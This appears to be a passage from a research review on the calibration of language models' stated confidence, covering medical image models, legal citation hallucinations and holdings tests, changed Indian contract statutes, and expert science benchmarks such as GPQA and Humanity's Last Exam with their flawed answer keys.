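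Of two medical models tested on questions about medical images, one was worse calibrated than the general models and the other was better. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, measured stated confidence on 1,179 such questions. LLaVA-Med, fine-tuned for biomedicine, had an average ECE of 44.3%, compared with 32.7% and 27.7% for the general models LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo. Du and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on examples from one field may damage calibration. But the lowest ECE, 25.6%, belonged to MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it imitate examples. The method of training may therefore matter more than its subject. Stated confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones in any of the models, with AUROC values between 0.49 and 0.57.

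Testoni and Calixto likewise describe biomedical models as often overconfident. Their clearest case is again OpenBioLLM. On questions about procedures, the hardest kind, it had the highest accuracy of any model but the worst calibration and discrimination. It did well on biomedical engineering.

All of these are open models, and most are small. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of medical data. LLaVA-Med and Molmo differ in many ways besides medical training. Keng and Sun come closest because their two models share an architecture and a size, but UltraMedical's developers also used their own training procedure, which could have caused the overconfidence by itself. Keng and Sun also tried to train a controlled medical version, but the results were too unreliable to use.

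## Law: missing authority and changed statutes

Courts decide cases on authority, meaning the statutes and earlier decisions that bind or may persuade a judge. A model can get the law wrong by inventing or misreading an authority, or by stating a rule that was correct until the legislature changed it.

### Invented decisions

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four language models on American case law, using 5,000 published decisions from each level of the federal courts (the district courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court). Some questions asked for basic facts, such as which court decided the case or which judge wrote the opinion. Others asked for a quotation, or whether two decisions agreed. On questions with a recorded answer, GPT-4 gave false information 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

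All four models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts. Among the courts of appeals, they did best on the circuits that include California, New York, Pennsylvania and Maine, and generally did worse on those in the middle of the country. Their worst circuit was the District of Columbia Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential, so a court's prominence doesn't fully explain how well the models did.

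Dahl and colleagues also gave each answer a confidence score and compared the scores with the share of answers that were true. The expected calibration error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2, and the models tended to be overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest false statements but was worse calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Calibration was also worse for lower courts and for complex questions. The differences between circuits are only in how often answers were false, so they do not show that confidence is less reliable in some regions than in others.

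The pattern by court could appear without any special failure on obscure law, if confidence stayed the same while accuracy fell. Calibration was also poor on questions about which court decided a case and who wrote the opinion, because the models named famous courts and judges too often. Anyone who opens the decision can check those answers, so poor calibration in this study was not confined to questions that take a lawyer to check.

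Most of the models also often answered questions that rested on false premises. Dahl and colleagues asked about dissents that the named judge had never written, and about the year in which the Supreme Court overruled decisions that it has never overruled. Llama 2 seldom supplied an answer, but in many of the questions about dissents it avoided doing so by denying that a real case or a real judge existed. People without a lawyer are the most likely to ask such questions, since they may not know enough law to see that the premise is false.

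### False citations in court

*AI Hallucination Cases*, by Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had 1,455 entries in May 2026, 2,203 by 19 October (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*) and 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, so the list omits inventions that nobody noticed.

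*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In the best-known one, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for a filing that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. The lawyers had the training to check the citations but did not use it. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

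Invented decisions are also the easiest mistake for an outsider to catch. Hicks notes that a free search on the website CourtListener shows whether a decision exists. Checking whether the decision supports the point at issue takes a careful reading. Lawyers find out whether a later court has overturned it by using a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions, and the established ones require a paid subscription. According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 cases involved a real authority that did not support the claim. A layperson who looked up those citations would have found the decisions and might have felt reassured.

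New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin told Robert that the decline is mostly due to better models and tools, and that there are not many cases, all things considered. Demir is less optimistic and cites a benchmark by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson in which invented citations did not decline consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented more citations than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Demir also cites an evaluation of commercial research tools that search legal databases before answering. The tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations.

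Charlotin's list can't settle the disagreement, because the number of cases also depends on how many people use AI, how many of them check its output, and how often courts notice errors. The list also doesn't record how confident the models were, so it shows the consequences of accepting wrong answers but not whether a confidence score would have warned anyone.

### Choosing a holding when none is right

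Demir tested whether models notice when the authority they need is missing. The test uses CaseHOLD, a collection of passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, but the creators of CaseHOLD removed the court's statement of that case's holding, the legal conclusion it stands for. The model has to pick the missing words from five options. The four wrong options are real, similarly worded holdings from other citations.

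Demir added a sixth option, stating that none of the listed holdings is right, to all 5,314 test questions. In 1,670 randomly chosen questions, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. The other 3,644 questions kept the correct holding, so a model that chose the sixth option there was abstaining needlessly.

Six of the ten models were ordinary generative models. The other four, including Jev, were decision models, which are built on language models but return only a probability for each option. This suits citation checking, where the user already has the claim and only needs to know whether an authority supports it.

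| Model | Type | Correct on original questions | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
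| Mistral Small | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The generative models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the questions that had no right one. Accuracy on the original questions is a poor predictor of this error. Claude Haiku 5.5 was more accurate than GLM 5.3 Flash on those questions, but it picked a holding far more often when none was right.

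Jev made the fewest such mistakes, but it also abstained on more than a quarter of the questions that did have a right answer. Its caution is largely due to its threshold for abstaining. The probability that a decision model gives to "none" can serve as a warning signal, and Demir measured how well it separates questions without a right holding from the rest. The AUROC was 0.784 for Jev, 0.856 for d1-ultra and 0.887 for pplx-decider. So pplx-decider had a better signal than Jev but was much more likely to pick a holding. A user can correct that by lowering the probability of "none" needed to abstain.

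Gemini still did better when Demir adjusted pplx-decider to abstain needlessly as often as Gemini does. Gemini recognised 62.2% of the questions without a right holding, and pplx-decider recognised 57.7%. The main advantages of the decision models are that users can choose how cautious the models should be and that they are cheap. A thousand questions cost about one cent with pplx-decider and 66 cents with Gemini.

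### Confidence in the wrong holding

In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The model picked a holding in 60% of the questions that had no correct holding, with an average confidence of 91% in those wrong picks. Its expected calibration error over all 1,000 questions was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. The main experiment did not ask generative models for their confidence.

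The stated confidence was too high, but it still helped separate better answers from worse ones. When Demir treated every answer with less than 90% confidence as an abstention, wrong picks fell to about the same level as when a decision model checked GPT-6 Luna's answers. Finding that 90% was a suitable cut-off required questions with known answers. A litigant who saw "91%" next to a citation would have had no reason to treat it as borderline.

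Ignorance of the case law does not fully explain the failure. On a sample of 406 ordinary questions, Demir showed the models only the citation of the earlier case, not the surrounding passage. Gemini still picked the right holding 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The models can also work from the passage alone, since replacing all names and citations with invented ones lowered their scores by at most 5.7 points. A model can evidently recognise the right holding when it is listed and still fail to notice when it is missing. GPT-5 showed a similar weakness when researchers removed the correct diagnosis from medical questions.

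Demir's rates are unlikely to match those in legal practice. All six generative models are inexpensive, and those with a reasoning setting ran at the lowest level above none. A lawyer checking a citation would also open the cited decision, whereas CaseHOLD supplies only the passage that cites it. Nobody knows how often the right authority is missing from real search results, so the test's 31% may be too high or too low. The experiment also doesn't cover authorities that are unusable because a higher court has overruled them or because they come from the wrong jurisdiction.

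### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Demir then combined the two types of model. Under the simplest policy, the system accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gives the same one, and otherwise sends the question to a person. On the 3,720 questions set aside for this comparison, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4%. Needless reviews, where the right holding was available but the system did not accept it, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added about 1% to the cost.

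Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. Demir scores each policy as

$$\text{cost} = k \times \text{wrong citations} + \text{needless reviews}$$

where *k* is the harm of a wrong citation relative to that of a needless review. For Gemini and pplx-decider, the policy pays off once *k* exceeds about 1.1. A false citation can lead to a fine and a review costs a lawyer some reading time, so *k* is probably well above that, though Demir knows of no measurement of it. With *k* at 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2% or less.

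The figures understate how often the user is left without a citation, because a flag counts as a correct answer when the right holding is missing. Including those flags, roughly 35% to 44% of all questions ended without an accepted holding. About 14% to 17% of the accepted holdings were still wrong, compared with about 24% for Gemini alone. Agreement makes an answer more trustworthy, but two models can choose the same wrong holding. A law firm can give the flagged questions to one of its lawyers, while someone in Dela Torre's position has nobody to send them to. Still, a warning that the models disagreed might have been a reason to keep her attorney.

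Demir also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate Jev's probabilities on 10,000 questions, without showing it the right answers. Its accuracy rose from 43.6% to 63.8%, almost the same as Jev's, and its ECE fell from 0.504 to 0.025. Training on the right answers instead gave 74.9% accuracy and an ECE of 0.023, but when no holding was right, that model still picked one 38.1% of the time, compared with 31.2%. A law firm could run either version on its own computers without sending client documents elsewhere. Demir tested both versions on the kind of question they were trained on, so the low ECE may not carry over to other legal work.

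### When the statute has changed

CaseHOLD tests knowledge of old decisions, but a litigant needs current law. For *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), John, Singh and Panachakel wrote 60 short cases on Indian contract law. Fifty concern established principles, such as offer and acceptance. The other ten concern specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Indian judges used to have discretion over such orders, but amendments in 2018 made them the normal remedy, with exceptions.

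In early 2026, John and colleagues gave the cases to three services as ordinary users would: ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, the free version of Perplexity (which searches the web), and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. They asked each for a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Their main measure was the high-confidence error rate, the share of all cases in which the service answered wrongly and rated its confidence 9 or 10.

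| Service | Correct, all 60 cases | Correct, 10 cases on the amendments | Average confidence | High-confidence error rate | Errors rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 88.3% | 7 | 9.4 | 6.7% | 4 of 7 |
| Perplexity | 76.7% | 6 | 8.8 | 15.0% | 9 of 14 |
| Meta AI | 68.3% | 5 | 9.1 | 31.7% | 19 of 19 |

The high-confidence error rate depends on accuracy as well as confidence, since a model that makes fewer mistakes will also make fewer confident ones. The last column separates the two. Meta AI rated all 19 of its errors 9 or 10. Its ratings averaged 9.1 overall, so those for its correct answers can have averaged at most about 9.2, which made the ratings almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. ChatGPT and Perplexity rated more than a third of their errors below 9.

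One of Perplexity's mistakes concerned a buyer who, after the seller broke a contract, immediately hired someone else to complete the transaction and sued the seller for the cost. The amended act requires the buyer to give at least 30 days' written notice first, but Perplexity described a "7-day cure period" that does not exist. To a layperson, a made-up notice period looks much like a real one, although a reader who found the right section of the act could correct it in a minute.

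With only 60 cases, the error rates are imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about 3% to 16% for ChatGPT and from 21% to 44% for Meta AI. The evidence about the amendments is weaker still. Each service scored about 20 points lower on the ten amendment cases than on the other fifty, a difference of roughly two questions. Each also got only one more case right on damages, a category of established law, than on the amendments. At least one of the ten, a control question on deadlines in property sales, does not depend on the amendments. John and colleagues give average confidence only for the whole set, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT or Perplexity reported lower confidence when the law had changed. Meta AI did not on the five of those ten cases that it got wrong.

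The prompt may have raised the models' confidence ratings. It told each model to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, and John and colleagues acknowledge that this pressured the models to sound certain. In one case, the demand for a definitive verdict conflicted with the marking scheme. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the amendments did not apply to earlier contracts, but recalled that ruling in 2024, leaving the question open. An answer had to mention this uncertainty to be marked correct. Meta AI answered as if the matter were settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. It deserves criticism for the rating, but less for the definite verdict, because the prompt demanded one.

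John and colleagues suggest that the models suffer from "precedent overfitting". Courts applied the old rule for decades, so judgments that state it far outnumber texts about the new one, and a model trained on both may favour the more frequent rule. This would also explain the models' high confidence, because thousands of judgments state the old rule consistently and none of them indicates that parliament later changed it. A layperson who looked up those judgments would find the same rule the model gave.

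John and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation remains a hypothesis, because they could not inspect the models' training data. Old training text alone can't account for Perplexity's errors, since it searches the web before it answers, although a search can also return outdated judgments. The results of Dahl and colleagues partly fit the hypothesis. The models they tested made the most mistakes on the Supreme Court's newest and oldest cases and the fewest on cases from the 1950s and 1960s. But the newest cases may have been missing from the training data, whereas the Indian amendments were several years old when John and colleagues ran their test.

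In a survey for the same study, 380 Indian law students reported how often they check AI answers against a textbook or law report. Those who had come across invented citations several times averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale, while those who had never come across one averaged 2.8. Finding invented citations may lead students to check more often, or students who check more often may find more of them.

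### Law compared with medicine

Whether a legal answer is correct depends on where the dispute takes place as well as when. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a study by Curran and colleagues that set the same legal scenarios in different cities. The hallucination rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. A layperson may not notice when a model has applied the law of the wrong place.

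Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* that law differs from medicine because the truth of a legal claim depends on jurisdiction, date and the rank of its source, while medical claims rest on a mostly stable biology. They compared seven models on medical licensing questions from MedQA and on 1,127 new questions about how one European Union act affects another, for instance by repealing it. The models answered first without documents, then with helpful documents, and finally with documents altered to mislead them, for example by changing the date a rule took effect. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models.

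| Model | EU law: no documents | EU law: helpful | EU law: altered | MedQA: no documents | MedQA: helpful | MedQA: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 68.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |

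Helpful documents raised accuracy by 20 to 35 points in law but by less than 3 in medicine. This difference is partly due to the study's design, because Molfetta and colleagues wanted legal questions that nobody could answer without the source texts.

Molfetta and colleagues call accuracy with altered documents "knowledge confidence", but they did not ask the models how sure they were. Their results therefore show how far models defer to a source, but not whether the models' confidence is calibrated. Nor do they show that altered documents generally cause more trouble in law than in medicine. Four of the seven models, including Llama and Mistral, scored lower on the altered medical questions than on the altered legal ones. The two GPT-OSS models account for the large difference in the other direction.

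Deferring to documents can be the right choice in law. A model that trusted the text of India's amended act over its memory of older judgments would have done better in the test by John and colleagues. The prompt used by Molfetta and colleagues allowed the models to disregard misleading documents, but a model can check a false date in an official-looking text against little except its own memory. When Gemini answered questions about implicit repeal, in which a later act displaces an earlier one without expressly repealing it, its accuracy was 98.8% with the genuine texts and 4.7% with altered ones. An overseer who supplies an outdated statute may therefore get a wrong answer with a citation that matches the document exactly.

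### When judges disagree

Calibration is harder to measure where experts disagree about the right answer, as judges sometimes do. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 federal appeals in which one of three judges dissented. They had a model summarise the facts and the best arguments for each side, then asked three other models who should win. Each of the three answered every question 20 times, with settings meant to remove randomness.

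Gemini 1.5 changed its answer at least once on 50.4% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Claude 3.5 on 10.6%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. But Claude's greater consistency did not make it more accurate. Claude agreed with the court 52.9% of the time and GPT-4o 53.9%, where a coin toss would give 50%. Using output consistency as a measure of Claude's confidence would have given an average confidence of at least 94%, more than 40 points above its accuracy. Settings that allow more randomness would probably have narrowed the gap.

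A legal expert reviewed pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. Disagreeing with the court is a weaker kind of error than inventing a citation, since one of the three judges would have agreed with the model. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose divided cases on purpose and told the summarising model to present both sides with equal strength, so the low accuracy is weak evidence about performance on ordinary legal questions. On questions like these, a well-calibrated model would give its preferred side a probability not far above 50%, and a client could see from this that the case could go either way.

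## Advanced science: the hardest exam questions

Answers to the hardest science questions are harder to check than a legal citation or the name of a nonexistent organ, which lawyers and physicians can usually catch. Even a capable outsider with a search engine can't tell whether such an answer is right, and experts often can't either. Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A (GPQA) measures this difficulty with four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are meant to resist a web search. According to LabIndex, a catalogue of AI benchmarks, people with doctorates in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes that were clear in retrospect. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access scored 34%, where guessing would give 25%. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 12%.

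Models overtook both groups long ago. Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which experts scored 81.3%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%. Vals AI, which also tests models independently, stopped adding new models to its *GPQA Diamond* results because the scores no longer distinguished them. The research institute Epoch AI also calls GPQA clearly saturated.

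Suppose an overseer checks GPT-6 Astra by solving the questions independently, and makes mistakes unrelated to the model's. A non-expert who is right 34% of the time would disagree with the model on about two thirds of the questions. The model would be wrong in about 4% of those disagreements, hardly more than its overall error rate of 3.7%, so the overseer would learn almost nothing from a disagreement. An expert who is right 81.3% of the time would disagree on about a fifth of the questions, and the model would still be right in roughly five of every six disagreements. These figures are rough, partly because the 34% comes from the full set and not from Diamond. Reading the model's explanation could help an overseer find an error, but it could also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

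GPQA is no longer very useful for studying models' confidence. A model that makes only seven errors would be almost perfectly calibrated if it gave 96% confidence to every answer, and seven errors are too few to show whether it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Studying confidence requires questions that models get wrong more often.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes and collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Of the 2,500 public questions, 41% are in mathematics, 11% in biology and medicine, 9% in physics and 7% in chemistry. About a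 quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail muscles supports.

The prompt told each model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. A second model, o3-mini, compared the answer with the answer key and extracted the confidence score, recording 100% if there was none. Phan and colleagues then computed a root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which differs from ECE in squaring the gap in each band before averaging:

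$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never lower than the ECE for the same bands. It is also never lower than overconfidence, so adding a model's RMS error to its accuracy gives an upper limit on its average confidence, shown in the last column below. The first eight rows come from Phan and colleagues, and the last four from Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale's results as of May 2026.

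| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Ceiling on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 93% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 | 82% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
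| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |

The five models tested at launch, listed first in the table, had errors ranging from 73 to 89. The four newest models in the table had errors from 38 to 51. By late November 2026, the leading model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39. The second had 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20, the lowest on the leaderboard.

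The gap between confidence and accuracy has narrowed, but not always because models became more cautious. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, accuracy rose by 42 points and calibration error fell by 37. A model that always stated about 95% confidence would have produced the same improvement just by getting more questions right. The runner-up on the November leaderboard, however, must have expressed real doubt about many answers, because its average confidence can't have been much above two thirds. Its confidence was still typically off by about 20 points.

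Newer results often omit calibration. In September 2026, the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 80.2%. Scale Labs published a Diamond ranking in October that gives accuracy, including 53.2% for Gemini 4 Argon, but no calibration error.

### Why o3 had a lower calibration error

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, their calibration errors on HLE were well below those of earlier models. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) investigated why. They compared each model's error with the error it would have had if its confidence scores had been random numbers from 0 to 100. They also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, to see whether the new models were just less confident about everything.

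| Model | HLE: accuracy | HLE: average confidence | HLE: error | HLE: error with random confidence | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: average confidence | GSM8K: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 | 96.9% | 99% | 3 |
| o3-mini (text only on HLE) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 | 96.2% | 100% | 4 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 |

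On HLE, o1 was highly confident in most of its answers, while o3 spread its confidence almost evenly from 0% to 100%. But o3's calibration error was not significantly lower than random confidence levels would give, and Han and colleagues saw no strong relationship when they plotted accuracy against confidence. Random confidence is also a weak baseline, since o3 could have brought its error close to zero by stating 20% confidence for every answer.

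On the arithmetic test, o3 was underconfident, averaging 84% confidence on problems it almost always solved, so a general reduction in confidence explains part of its lower error on HLE. o4-mini remained 99% confident on arithmetic and dropped to 77% on HLE, so it did lower its confidence on harder questions, but not nearly enough.

Part of o3's underconfidence came from the prompt. When Han and colleagues asked it to explain its confidence score, its average confidence on GSM8K rose to 90% and its error fell from 24 to 9. o3 didn't provide the explanations, but when asked for them it no longer gave any scores below 50%.

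Small differences between the published errors should not be given much weight. o1's average confidence on HLE was 85 points above its accuracy, and under the formula the error can't be smaller than that gap, yet its reported error is 83. The formula also gives about 41 for random confidence at o3's accuracy, not 36. The confidence ceilings in the earlier table may therefore be a few points too low, and o3 may have done slightly better than random.

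### Questions chosen because models failed

HLE's organisers selected questions that models got wrong, which by itself makes the launch models look overconfident. Before submitting a question, each contributor had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more models if it contained no image. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed, while for a multiple-choice question one model could answer correctly, to allow for a lucky guess.

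A perfectly calibrated model might give 80% confidence to its answer on each of 1,000 draft questions and get 800 right. If the organisers reject those 800, the model's accuracy on the remaining 200 is zero, but its confidence is still 80%. It now looks overconfident by 80 percentage points, although the model hasn't changed. Only a model with no confidence in any of its answers would look calibrated after this selection. Four of the five launch models were among those used to screen the questions. They scored above zero mainly because models don't always give the same answer twice and sometimes guess correctly.

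Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the screening lowers accuracy, but they treat the calibration errors as evidence that models fail to recognise when questions exceed their abilities. The screening accounts for much of those errors, though probably not all. Contributors logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed the screening, so o1 can have solved at most about 81% of the drafts. If it had been perfectly calibrated on them, its average confidence would also have been at most about 81%, and lower on the drafts it got wrong. Its average confidence on the final questions was 93%. The screening is unlikely to explain this gap of at least 12 points, unless o1 was unusually confident on the drafts that the other models also got wrong.

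For later models, the effect of screening depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the models used to screen the questions. Suppose a newer model gives 90% confidence to its answers on the same 1,000 drafts and gets 900 right. If its 100 mistakes are spread evenly, it gets 180 of the 200 questions that passed screening right and still looks calibrated. But if all its mistakes are among those 200, it gets only half of them right and looks overconfident by 40 points. Recent models could show calibration errors of 38 to 51 even if they were fairly well calibrated on an unfiltered set of expert questions.

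The overlap is incomplete, but its actual size is unknown. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* records results on individual questions for 19 later models and systems. Some questions have a solve rate of 0% among the models with recorded results, while others have rates of 44%, 78% or 100%. However, the selection may be starting again with HLE-Rolling, an updated version of the exam. Scale Labs reports that the organisers replaced some easy questions with harder ones in September 2026. If they judged difficulty by current models' performance, those models will look more overconfident on the new version for the same reason.

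Overconfidence on hard questions is a wider tendency, and the objection limits what HLE shows about a model's confidence on scientific questions in general. But for an overseer whose questions resemble those on HLE, a stated confidence of 90% is still too high, whatever the reason.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

When the answer key is wrong, calibration measurements also count correct answers as mistakes. One HLE question described a patient with a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements and asked where the damage was. The key gave the reticular formation, but the correct answer is the midbrain, according to *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If a model had answered "midbrain" with 95% confidence, HLE would have recorded its correct answer as a serious case of overconfidence.

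If a calibrated model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers, 90 of them are right. If the answer key is wrong on 20 of those questions, spread evenly across the model's right and wrong answers, only 72 answers match the key. The model then appears overconfident by 18 points. Its measured discrimination also falls, because some of its most confident correct answers count as errors.

Estimates of how many of the exam's answers are wrong vary with the subject and the standard of proof. In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions and concluded that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers on the whole exam. For a subset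 in biology, chemistry and health, they put the rate at about 18% when several reviewers discuss each question, and at 25% when one dissenting reviewer is enough to count as disagreement.

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions corrected a worked solution or notation rather than the answer key. Among the questions that failed the first review, the key was wrong for 36.8% in mathematics and 38.2% in biology and medicine. These figures exclude the questions that passed, so they are not error rates for the whole exam. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers could confirm the key for fewer than 30% of the questions that failed the first review, and most of the rest remained uncertain.

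The screening probably increased the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys. A model that answers one of these correctly doesn't match the key, so the screening marks its answer wrong and keeps the question. If the models solve 80% of the other 950 drafts, 190 remain. Wrong keys then make up 50 of 240 questions, or 21%, compared with 5% before the screening. The prizes rewarded questions that the models got wrong, and a wrong key could produce such a question, even by accident.

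Zhai and colleagues tested several models on the text questions before and after making corrections. The last two columns below cover only questions whose wording or answer key they changed.

| Model | All questions: accuracy | All questions: error | Corrected questions: accuracy | Corrected questions: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45 → 36 | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40 → 32 | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59 → 27 |
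| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56 → 49 | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74 → 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56 → 46 | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70 → 28 |

The corrections cut the calibration error sharply on the questions they affected, but by only 7 to 10 points over the whole set for every model tested. Wrong answer keys and badly worded questions therefore explain less than half of the measured error. The remaining error ranges from 32 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 63 for Grok 4.1. It still includes the effect of selection, and probably some errors in the questions the reviewers left as uncertain.

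These improvements may be somewhat overstated. Zhai and colleagues used models to flag suspicious answer keys and propose corrections, and the models proposing corrections could see earlier answers from other models. Human experts made the final decisions, but the process could still have favoured answers that models tend to give. After the corrections, all four models in the table scored higher on the corrected questions than on the exam as a whole. That could reflect such a bias, or many of these questions may always have been easy and passed the screening only because the key was wrong.

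Models were also somewhat less confident when questions were badly written. When Zhai and colleagues corrected the faulty wording, the models' average confidence on those questions rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points. An unexpectedly low confidence score might therefore prompt an overseer to reread the question, though a difference of a few points would be hard to notice in a single answer.

### When experts cannot check the answers

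The people who built and audited HLE were in much the same position as an overseer. Reviewers with graduate degrees examined each question, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify the full solution. The Decoder reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. For the later audits, students from leading American universities worked through samples of 200 questions, then discussed suspected errors with the organisers and the question writers until they agreed. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

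Some questions also rest on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which other experts often can't confirm from published work. Phan and colleagues defend these questions as a way to test knowledge that isn't readily available online. But anyone who uses the answer key to measure a model's calibration has to trust the contributor's answer.

Disputed answer keys also limit how precisely anyone can measure the best models. According to LabIndex, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, or about 16, may be invalid. GPT-6 Astra missed only about seven. Either the estimate is too high, or the model chose the answer in the key for at least nine faulty questions. Either way, its few remaining errors can't show whether its confidence is justified until someone confirms that they are errors. Machine-checked proofs could settle some of these disputes in mathematics, but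 a dispute over the number of tendons in a hummingbird's tail would require an anatomist and perhaps a dissection.

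## Is the cause the field or the difficulty?

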